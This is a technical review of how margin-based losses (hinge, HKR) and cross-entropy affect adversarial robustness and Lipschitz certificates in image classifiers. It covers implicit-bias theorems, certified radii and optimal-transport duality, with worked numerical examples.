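# Margin-based losses versus cross-entropy for adversarially robust classification

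## Losses, margins and robustness certificates

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit a set of labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy. Margin-based losses, such as the hinge loss known from support vector machines, set a target for how far the correct class's score should exceed the others. Researchers have long asked whether that target helps make a classifier adversarially robust, meaning that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its prediction.

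Ordinary training does not give this property. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a perturbation found through optimisation. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks the same to a person as a legitimate one but that the network gets wrong. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, because the perturbation must point in a particular direction. Robustness therefore depends on the worst point in a small ball around the input. Work on certificates mostly measures the ball by Euclidean distance, while much of the work on adversarial training limits the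 largest change to any single pixel.

### The two losses

Ideally, training would minimise the error rate. But the error on one example is a step function, equal to 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it has no slope an optimiser can use to adjust the weights. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate loss, which has usable slopes and is low when the predictions are right.

With two classes, a network can output a single score f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The label y is +1 or -1, and the product y f(x) is the score margin. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. With several classes, the score margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score.

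The hinge loss with target m is

max(0, m - y f(x)).

When an example's score margin is below the target, the hinge loss has slope -1 with respect to that margin, so the margin gradients of all such examples are weighted equally in training. Above the target, both the loss and its slope are zero, so the example does not affect the weight updates.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For two classes, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, write it as

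-log σ(τ y f(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-t)).

The factor τ is the temperature, which defaults to 1 in most software. The slope of the loss with respect to the score margin is -τ/(1 + e^(τ y f(x))). It approaches -τ for badly misclassified examples, equals -τ/2 at the decision boundary, and approaches zero without reaching it as the score margin grows.

| Score margin | Slope of hinge loss, m = 1 | Slope of cross-entropy, τ = 1 | Slope of cross-entropy, τ = 10 |
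|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -1 | -0.73 | -10.0 |
| 0 | -1 | -0.50 | -5.0 |
| 0.5 | -1 | -0.38 | -0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | -0.12 | -0.00000002 |
| 5 | 0 | -0.007 | practically 0 |

The gradient of cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but how small it gets depends heavily on τ. An example with a score margin of 2 has almost no effect on training at τ = 10, much as it would under the hinge loss, but still has an effect at τ = 1. With several classes, cross-entropy multiplies all the scores by τ, converts them to probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Some papers, including *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), divide by the temperature instead, so a temperature of 0.1 in their notation is τ = 10 here.

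Two related losses recur in the literature. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) proposed the Hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*. It adds a weighted hinge penalty to a term that rewards a larger score margin on every example, however large the margin already is. Offset cross-entropy subtracts a constant from the true class's score before computing the loss, which gives cross-entropy a margin target.

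### Two things called margin

Robustness depends on a different quantity, the input margin, which is the distance from an example to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If the input margin is 0.3, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the prediction. Papers often call both quantities "the margin", which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes as confusing. The confusion matters when choosing a loss, because hinge loss and cross-entropy both act on the score margin.

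A single pass through the network gives the score margin exactly, but computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable, as Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*. They approximate it by treating the scores as linear near the input. The estimated distance to the boundary is then the gap between two scores divided by how fast that gap shrinks with distance. A gap of 5 that shrinks by 50 per unit of distance puts the boundary about 0.1 away, while a gap of 1 that shrinks by 2 per unit puts it about 0.5 away.

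In some networks the score margin is still a decent guide to which examples are fragile. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) examined adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs. They estimated each input margin with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, then checked whether score margins and input margins ranked the test images in the same order. In most models the rankings largely agreed, with rank correlations of up to 0.86. The link was much weaker in two CIFAR-10 models, both of which, surprisingly, came from work on training methods that enlarge the input margin directly. Even the high correlations only describe how images rank within one model, so they don't justify comparing score margins between networks, which a comparison of losses would require.

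### From a score margin to a certified radius

What turns a score margin into a statement about distance is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) - f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x - z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z.

For two classes, let z be any point on the decision boundary, so that f(z) = 0. Because f is L-Lipschitz, |f(x)| = |f(x) - f(z)| ≤ L ‖x - z‖, and the distance from x to z is at least |f(x)|/L. Since this holds for every boundary point, no perturbation smaller than the certified radius |f(x)|/L can change the prediction.

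Several classes bring in a factor of √2, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the true class's score by a and a rival's score by b. The constant L now limits the whole vector of scores, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores can shrink by at most |a| + |b|. Under that limit the sum is largest when both changes have the same size, L‖δ‖/√2, with one score falling and the other rising, and it then equals √2 L‖δ‖. No rival can overtake the true class while the score margin exceeds this amount, and the certified radius is

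score margin / (√2 L).

The factor depends on conventions, which affects comparisons across papers. Serrurier and colleagues constrain each class's score separately to a Lipschitz constant of 1. Two scores can then each move by the full ‖δ‖ in opposite directions, so the certified radius is half the score margin.

A network with a smaller score margin can have a larger certified radius. For example, if a two-class network with L = 30 gives an image a score margin of 6, its certified radius is 6/30 = 0.2. If a second network with L = 2 gives the same image a score margin of 1, its certified radius is 1/2 = 0.5.

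Multiplying all the scores of the second network by ten raises the score margin to 10 and the Lipschitz constant to 20, so the certified radius is still 0.5. The decision boundary does not move either, because f(x) and 10 f(x) have the same sign everywhere. But cross-entropy at τ = 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.00005, and a hinge loss with target 5 falls from 4 to zero. An unconstrained network can therefore reduce either loss on correctly classified examples by inflating its scores, without becoming more robust. Chiron and colleagues prove the same invariance for several classes, and Béthune and colleagues use the same scaling to show that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant yields a function with L = 1 and the same predictions.

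Multiplying the scores by a temperature τ inside the loss has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant τ times as large. Rescaling the scores of a trained network does not change its robustness, but a temperature fixed before training changes the slope of the loss at each example, and therefore the learned decision boundary. Comparing hinge loss with cross-entropy only at τ = 1 therefore covers just one version of cross-entropy.

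The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin and can be much smaller than it. For a linear classifier the two are equal, and the Lipschitz constant L is the length of the weight vector. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) shows this for linear classification on top of a linear projection. In a deep network, the scores may change at the full rate L only in a region far from the example, and much more slowly near it. The certified radius also need not rank examples in the same order as the input margin, because a Lipschitz bound allows the example with the larger score margin to lie closer to the boundary, as Ngnawé and colleagues note.

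### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The product of the individual layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but it is very loose for a network trained in the usual way. In a small convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained an upper bound about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find near the data, and their certificates shrank by the same factor.

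The alternative is to build the bound into the network. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network whose layers all have constants of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz. For a linear layer, the constant in Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz if this value is at most 1 in every linear layer and the activation functions also have constants of at most 1.

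The standard activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, meets this condition but often makes the network's slope smaller than the limit allows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a network with such weights and ordinary element-by-element activations can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. Such networks cannot represent even the absolute value function. This weakens certificates, because the lower bound |f(x)| equals the true distance to the boundary only where the score falls at the full permitted rate on the way there. Their remedy, GroupSort, splits the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting is nonlinear, but it only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient that passes through it. They paired GroupSort with weight matrices whose singular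 values all equal 1, a property that an iterative procedure restores at every training step.

Later designs differ mainly in how they enforce the constraint. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU becomes workable again in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The comparisons of losses under a hard constraint therefore mostly involve convolutional image classifiers.

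Brau and colleagues also show the constraint's effect at a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a score margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a score margin of roughly 0.34. Its decision boundary was at least three times further away, even though its score margin was about a thirtieth as large.

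### Adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

Adversarial training seeks robustness without explicitly limiting L. At each step, an attack algorithm searches the ball around each training example for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on these perturbed examples. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still ranks adversarial training among the most widely used defences. The method does not guarantee robustness, because the search may miss the worst perturbation, in which case training minimises a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss. The choice of loss affects both the attack's search and the weight update.

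The goal is to measure each classifier's true robust accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test examples it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed examples, is the special case ε = 0. For larger radii, nobody can compute the true value on a network of useful size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead.

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. All of these examples are robust, but the certificate may be too loose to cover every robust example, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the fraction that the network still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. It is an upper bound because a stronger attack might cause more errors. If 550 of 1,000 test images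 are correctly classified and certified at ε, and 650 are still correctly classified under attack, the network's true robust accuracy on those images is between 55% and 65%.

Either bound can be misleading. The lower bound holds only if the value used for L is at least as large as the true constant. A common method of estimating singular values approaches them from below, which inflates the radius. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed certifier passed 98.42% of the test images in MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on nearly all of them. The upper bound depends on the attack used, and defences have repeatedly looked strong until someone tried a better one.

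Certified accuracy is hard to interpret when comparing losses because it can rise for two reasons. Training may move the decision boundary away from the data, which makes the classifier harder to fool. Or the boundary may stay where it is while the scores fall towards it at closer to the maximum rate the certificate allows for, which only makes the certificate less pessimistic. Hinge loss and cross-entropy both reward a larger score margin, which an unconstrained network can achieve very easily. A comparison therefore needs to establish which loss increases the input margin, the distance from the data to the boundary, and under which constraint.

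## Mathematical analysis of how hinge loss and cross-entropy treat the margin

Béthune and colleagues prove that score inflation in an unconstrained network makes its Lipschitz constant L grow to infinity if training drives the average cross-entropy to zero on a dataset that contains both labels.

The proof needs only two training examples, x with label +1 and z with label -1. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the average tends to zero, the losses on x and z do too. That requires f(x) to rise towards +∞ and f(z) to fall towards -∞. The distance between the two inputs stays the same, and

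L ≥ |f(x) - f(z)| / ‖x - z‖,

so L grows without limit. Because L is at most the product of the layers' constants, the norm of at least one weight matrix must diverge as well. The predicted probabilities on the training examples all approach 0 or 1, however ambiguous the images are.

The growth is slow, though. At τ = 1, a small loss ℓ corresponds to a score margin of about log(1/ℓ), so if x and z both have loss ℓ, L must be at least about 2 log(1/ℓ)/‖x - z‖. Cutting both losses from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles that bound. Real training also stops well short of the limit, since the gradients shrink along with the loss. On MNIST, Béthune and colleagues saw the norm of a convolutional network's weights grow fivefold over 25 epochs (passes through the training data), while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

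### Why a diverging Lipschitz constant need not hurt

A large L does not imply a small input margin. For example, the classifier f(x) = Wx with W > 0 correctly classifies two training examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = -1 with label -1. Its Lipschitz constant is W, but its decision boundary is at zero for every W, so both examples are always at distance 1 from the boundary.

| W | Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | Hinge loss, m = 1 | Lipschitz constant | Input margin |
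|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

No finite W minimises cross-entropy, but raising W only rescales the scores, so the certified radius stays at 1 too. Divergence is harmful only when L grows faster than the score margins, and the theorem does not establish whether it will.

Hinge loss reaches its minimum at W = 1, and increasing W further does not reduce it. This can be a disadvantage when the classifier has an intercept, because hinge loss can be zero even if the boundary is close to one of the examples. For instance, f(x) = 5x + 4 gives the two examples score margins of 9 and 1, so its hinge loss is zero, but its boundary is at x = -0.8, only 0.2 away from the negative example. Training with hinge loss alone would stop there. With cross-entropy, gradient descent would lower the intercept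 and move the boundary back towards the middle, because the slope of the loss is about 0.27 for the negative example and 0.0001 for the positive one.

A support vector machine avoids the problem by adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector w. In a linear classifier the input margin is the score margin divided by ‖w‖, so among all classifiers with score margins of at least 1, the one with the shortest w has the largest guaranteed input margin. In this example, that classifier is f(x) = x. A support vector machine's large margin therefore depends on the penalty as much as on the hinge loss. Béthune and colleagues likewise note that in unconstrained networks, hinge loss has a minimiser but comes with "no guarantees on margin".

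### The same losses under a Lipschitz limit

Cross-entropy also has a minimiser when the Lipschitz constant is capped at L, as Béthune and colleagues prove for inputs from a bounded set. In a sequence of L-Lipschitz functions whose losses approach the infimum, the scores must stay bounded. Each function varies by at most L times the diameter of the input set, so if its scores were very large, they would all have the same sign and it would misclassify one whole class at a very large loss. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a subsequence therefore converges uniformly, and its limit is also L-Lipschitz and attains the minimum.

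The minimum cross-entropy is above zero because the scores are finite. In the example on the line, with W at most 1 and τ = 1, it is 0.313. Individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the optimum, which cancel each other or push against the constraint. The slope with respect to the score margin is 0.27 at τ = 1, but only 0.0005 at τ = 10.

Under the limit L = 1, a score margin of 1 guarantees an input margin of at least 1, so the hinge target m becomes a distance, and its value matters a great deal. Suppose that f(x) = Wx + b, with W at most 1, in the two-example problem:

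- With m = 1, only W = 1 and b = 0 give zero loss, and the boundary lies exactly in the middle.
- With m = 0.5, any intercept between -0.5 and 0.5 gives zero loss at W = 1, and the smaller input margin can be as low as 0.5.
- With m = 2, the classifier cannot meet the target on both examples. At W = 1 the total loss is (2 - 1 - b) + (2 - 1 + b) = 2 for every b between -1 and 1, so the boundary may pass straight through a training example.

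Cross-entropy places the boundary midway between the two examples at every temperature, because moving it towards one example raises that example's loss more than it lowers the other's. At very small τ the loss is almost linear, so these changes nearly cancel. The example is unusually favourable to cross-entropy, since real data are rarely so symmetric and τ affects the boundary when they are not. In a toy experiment, Béthune and colleagues drew each class from two Gaussian clusters that held 90% and 10% of its probability. The 1-Lipschitz network treated the small clusters as noise at low τ and fitted them at high τ. Under a Lipschitz limit, m therefore needs tuning for hinge loss and τ for cross-entropy.

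### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

The best theoretical defence of cross-entropy in unconstrained models concerns the path that gradient descent takes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers f(x) = w·x on data that some such classifier separates perfectly. They proved that with a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

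w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score margin of at least 1, which is the support vector machine's solution. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so ŵ eventually dominates. The length of w diverges, but its direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest input margin on the training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes late training as steady growth in the norm with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

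This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. For a well-classified example, the slope of cross-entropy is roughly e^(-score margin). When w is long, an example with a score margin of 20 has about 0.00005 times the influence of one with a score margin of 10, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, which are the support vectors. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved convergence to the maximum margin for a large family of losses with fast-decaying tails and showed that it fails for heavier ones. Hinge loss is zero beyond its target, so without a weight penalty it does not push the classifier toward the maximum margin.

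The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. This fits the theory, although it concerns clean accuracy and not robustness. For linear models with the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues showed that the gap shrinks faster, at a rate of log(t)/√t, when step sizes grow to offset the vanishing gradients.

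### Low-rank features and the intercept

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*. They proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy can give a linear classifier a much smaller margin than a support vector machine would if the data lie in a low-dimensional affine subspace that does not contain the origin.

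Both theorems are right. They differ because the classifier in Soudry and colleagues' theorem has no intercept. The usual way to add one is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat its weight as the intercept b. As Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent then maximises the margin in the extended space, so it minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas a standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone.

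The effect appears with two points in the plane, (11, 1) with label +1 and (9, 1) with label -1. The vertical line halfway between them has the largest input margin, 1. It is given by w = (1, 0) and b = -10, so ‖w‖² + b² = 101. But the second coordinate is always 1, so its weight adds a constant to the score, just as b does. Splitting the -10 evenly between them gives w = (1, -5) and b = -5, which keeps both score margins the same and lowers ‖w‖² + b² to 51. Gradient descent converges to the direction of this tilted solution, whose input margin is 1/√26, or about 0.2.

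In general, Nar and colleagues show that the margin is at most

1/√(1/γ² + B²D),

where γ is the support vector machine's margin, B is the learned intercept after a fixed rescaling, and D is the sum of the squares of the coordinates that all the points share. They infer that poor margins become more likely as the data's dimension falls, because D then has more terms. That inference is shaky, since B also depends on D. In the example, B²D equals 100D/(1 + D)², which peaks at D = 1 and then declines. At D = 99 the input margin is back up to about 0.7.

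An easy remedy, without changing the loss, is to subtract the mean from the inputs, which makes D zero and, in the example, restores the full margin of 1. A support vector machine that penalised b² would find the same tilted boundary as cross-entropy, so the theorem is more about how the intercept is treated than about the loss. Nar and colleagues expect other well-known losses to fail in a similar way.

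They see a link to deep networks because the last layer is a linear classifier on learned features. When they trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes using gradient descent with momentum, those features spanned only two dimensions. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, 20 of 84 dimensions held almost all the variance. As an alternative, they propose differential training, which computes the loss on differences between the features of examples from opposite classes and so cancels any shared coordinates.

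For linear classifiers, Nar and colleagues proved that a logistic loss on these differences leads gradient descent to the support vector machine's direction, but in their neural networks it failed to produce a large input margin. A squared loss, (difference in scores - 1)², worked better. On planes versus horses, the network trained with it reached a clean accuracy of 94.65%, against 93.65% for cross-entropy, and a standard gradient-based attack failed on most of its test images. The squared loss penalises score differences above 1 as well as below it, so the network can't keep lowering the loss by inflating the scores. Nar and colleagues partly attribute the result to a smaller Lipschitz constant, which fits the account based on L better than the one based on low-rank features.

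### Worst-case perturbations of a linear classifier

For linear classifiers, the loss under the strongest possible attack has an exact formula. A perturbation δ changes the score margin from y f(x) to y f(x) + y w·δ. If the attacker can choose any δ of size at most ε, the lowest value of y w·δ is -ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1. The worst-case score margin is therefore

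y f(x) - ε‖w‖*.

Neither hinge loss nor cross-entropy increases as the score margin grows, so the same perturbation is the worst for both. The worst-case hinge loss is max(0, m - y f(x) + ε‖w‖*), and the worst-case cross-entropy at τ = 1 is log(1 + e^(-y f(x) + ε‖w‖*)).

If the attack is limited by Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of w. If it is limited by the largest change to any input value, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which can be far larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If every weight is 0.01 or -0.01, the length of w is about 0.55, but the absolute weights add up to about 31. Changing every input value by 8/255 can then lower the score margin by almost 1.

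Under adversarial training, score inflation helps only on examples that are already robust. Let d be an example's input margin, measured with the attacker's norm and negative if the example is misclassified. By the same formula, the worst-case score margin is ‖w‖*(d - ε), so scaling up the weights lowers cross-entropy on examples with d above ε and raises it on those with d below ε. If some linear classifier is robust on every training example, cross-entropy still has no finite minimiser, and again the direction of the weights matters. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that gradient descent converges to a robust version of the maximum-margin direction when the attacker can change each input value by only a limited amount. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension.

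Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a result specific to hinge loss in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009). Their attacker has a shared budget: the sizes of the perturbations, added up over the whole training set, may not exceed c. If no linear classifier separates the data, minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is equivalent to minimising

c‖w‖* + the sum of the ordinary hinge losses.

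With Euclidean perturbations, this is a support vector machine whose penalty is the length of w rather than its square. Hinge loss never rises by more than the score margin falls, so a budget of c adds at most c‖w‖* to the total loss. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the slope is -1. Data that are not separable always contain such an example. The slope of the logistic loss never reaches -1, so for that loss the penalty is only an upper bound. The theorem gives an exact robustness interpretation of a familiar penalty, but it does not compare the input margins that the two losses produce. It also assumes a weaker attacker than the usual one, who can perturb every example by ε.

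Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), it tends to maximise the "ℓ∞ margin", the score margin divided by the largest absolute weight. The term is confusing because robustness to a limited change in each pixel depends on the dual norm, which means dividing the score margin by the sum of the absolute weights. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, tends to maximise this second margin.

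Findings on Adam conflict. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes one analysis that found a bias towards the Euclidean margin and others that found a bias towards the ℓ∞ margin. The Euclidean result requires a small stabilising constant in Adam's update to eventually dominate, which makes Adam behave like gradient descent. *Watch Your Step* adds that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. The large-margin argument for cross-entropy therefore depends on the optimiser used with it.

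### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c^p for some fixed p. ReLU networks without intercepts have this property, with p equal to the number of layers. Writing θ for the vector of all weights, they define the normalised margin as

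the smallest y f(x) in the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^p.

Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The direction of the weights approaches points that meet the first-order optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) for minimising ‖θ‖²/2 while keeping every training example's score margin at 1 or more, though such points need not be true optima.

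In a fully connected ReLU network, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the input margin. This is because L is at most the product of the layers' norms, none of which exceeds ‖θ‖, so L is at most ‖θ‖^p. The bound can be very loose, however. In Lyu and Li's convolutional networks on MNIST, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and 0.0012 with one that rose as the loss fell. They also report that longer training noticeably improved Euclidean robustness on both training and test images, which is evidence in cross-entropy's favour.

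But a larger normalised margin can also go with a smaller input margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points in d dimensions, at right angles to each other and each at distance √d from the origin. Half have label +1 and half -1. Two networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU neurons, one per training point, both give every point a score margin of 1:

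- In the first, each neuron has a negative intercept and is active only near its own point. A perturbation has to be at least √d/2 long to change a prediction.
- In the second, the intercepts are zero and the input weights are half as large. Every training point then sits right at the threshold where the other neurons switch on, so one small perturbation can activate all the neurons of the opposite class. A perturbation of length 2√2 changes the prediction.

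For d = 1,000, the first network withstands perturbations of up to 15.8, while a perturbation of 2.8 fools the second. ‖θ‖² is 2,004 for the first and 1,001 for the second, so the second has the larger normalised margin even though it is less robust.

Vardi and colleagues then proved that every KKT point is fragile in this sense when the training points are nearly at right angles, of equal length and few enough relative to the dimension. For a roughly balanced dataset of n points, perturbations of order √(d/n) along a single direction make the network misclassify all of them. For the same data there is a robust network that misclassifies points only under perturbations of order √d. The limit on n is the theorem's main weakness, but their experiments suggest that it is not essential. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000, and one shared perturbation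 much shorter than √d still changed the predicted class of every point on the margin, which included at least 92% of the training points. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of the restrictions, so the training set can be much larger than the dimension and the result covers new test points. Their data come from k well-separated clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, it converges to a two-layer network that classifies new points accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can fool it. Again, a network exists that withstands perturbations of order √d. It has one neuron for each cluster, so near any point its output is sensitive to only one direction. The trained network is sensitive to all k directions,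 so an attacker can combine small steps along each. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is far more robust than the trained network.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a closely related mechanism, in which gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weight vector a weighted average of useful features instead of devoting separate neurons to different features. These theorems cover shallow networks on idealised data and don't establish how much of the fragility of large image classifiers has the same cause.

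They also give no reason to prefer hinge loss. Suppose someone trains the same two-layer network with hinge loss at m = 1 plus a small penalty on ‖θ‖², and training settles at a stationary point where every example meets the target. At that point, the gradient of the penalty equals a non-negative combination of the score-margin gradients of examples whose score margin is exactly 1. These are the KKT conditions of the same problem that Lyu and Li associate with cross-entropy. The fragility results cover every KKT point, so they also apply to this hinge-trained network under the same assumptions about the data.

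## Mathematical analysis of the Hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

In a 1-Lipschitz network, hinge loss provides no incentive to increase an example's certified radius beyond the target m, even if the decision boundary could be much further away. The HKR loss adds a term that decreases without limit as score margins grow. Serrurier and colleagues took this term from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, which already includes the restriction to 1-Lipschitz functions.

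### The Wasserstein-1 distance and its dual

Let P be the distribution of inputs with label +1 and Q the distribution of inputs with label -1. A transport plan π moves P onto Q by sending the probability at each point x to one or more destinations z. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest average distance that any plan can achieve:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E[‖x - z‖], for pairs (x, z) drawn from π.

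If the training set has n examples of each class, at least one optimal transport plan is a one-to-one matching, so W is the smallest possible average distance between matched examples.

By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the same number is also

W(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E_P[f(x)] - E_Q[f(z)],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two classes. One half of this is easy to prove. For any plan and any f, the difference in averages equals the average of f(x) - f(z) over the plan's pairs, and a 1-Lipschitz function cannot change by more than ‖x - z‖ between x and z. So no f can exceed the cost of any plan. The theorem adds that the best f matches the cost of the best plan. Such an f is a Wasserstein potential. For practically every pair in the best plan, f(x) - f(z) must equal ‖x - z‖, so the score falls at the full rate of 1 along the straight line from x to z. Wasserstein GANs,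 a kind of image generator, train a network to approximate this potential for real and generated images.

The dual also measures robustness. In a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, |f(x)| is the certified radius. Béthune and colleagues count it as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, because they consider a confident mistake worse than a hesitant one. This signed radius is y f(x), and they define a class's mean certifiable robustness as its average over that class. The means for the two classes add up to E_P[f(x)] - E_Q[f(z)], the quantity the dual maximizes. A Wasserstein potential therefore has the highest mean certifiable robustness of any 1-Lipschitz function.

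### Why the potential can be a poor classifier

Adding a constant to f changes neither its Lipschitz constant nor the difference between the class averages, so the dual does not determine where f crosses zero. Serrurier and colleagues centre f by subtracting the midpoint of the two class averages, then classify by its sign. On the two-moons problem, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, this classifier is better than guessing but inaccurate. The two classes' values of f overlap, even though a curve can easily separate the crescents.

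No threshold can fix this in general. Béthune and colleagues alternate the two classes along a line, with +1 examples at 0, 4, 8, ... and -1 examples at 3, 7, 11, .... The best plan moves each +1 example three units to the right, so W = 3. Any potential must fall by exactly 3 from each +1 example to its partner and can rise by at most 1 before the next +1 example, so it falls by at least 2 from one +1 example to the next.

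A threshold T classifies both members of a pair correctly only if the +1 example's score lies between T and T + 3. At most two pairs meet this condition, and each of the others has one error. With n pairs, the classifier therefore gets at most n + 2 of the 2n points right. (The paper's proof gives n + 1, which does not affect the limit.) For 20 pairs that is 22 of 40, or 55%, and the error rate approaches one half as n grows. A perfect classifier still exists, because examples of different classes are always at least 1 apart.

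The potential's high average comes from its slopes and depends little on which side of zero the scores are on. For 20 pairs, the centred potential that varies least has an average signed certificate of 1.5, but some examples have a score of 17.5 on the wrong side of zero. It certifies 20 of the 40 points at radius 1. A constant classifier, which assigns every point to one class, can certify as many at any radius. The potential is thus the most robust classifier only by mean certifiable robustness, and the ranking by certified accuracy can be very different.

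### Adding the hinge term

The HKR loss for one example is

-y f(x) + α max(0, m - y f(x)).

The slope of the loss with respect to the score margin is -(1 + α) below the target m and -1 above it, so an example that misses the target has 1 + α times the influence of one that meets it. The linear term spreads the two classes' scores apart, while the hinge term penalizes any examples left below the target.

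DEEL's *Example 2*, a notebook for the code library that grew out of this work, shows how the two terms behave on the two-moons dataset. Training accuracy rose from 63% in the first epoch to about 100% in the fourth. Over the next six epochs accuracy hardly changed, but the separation measured by the Kantorovich-Rubinstein term rose from 0.52 to 0.79.

Values of α are not comparable across publications. Serrurier and colleagues' original loss uses the difference between the two class averages instead of the average of y f(x). With balanced classes, that difference is twice as large, so their setting of 50 corresponds to α = 25 in the formula above. The notebook's α of 0.98 is a share of the total weight, with 0.02 left for the plain term, a ratio of 49 to 1.

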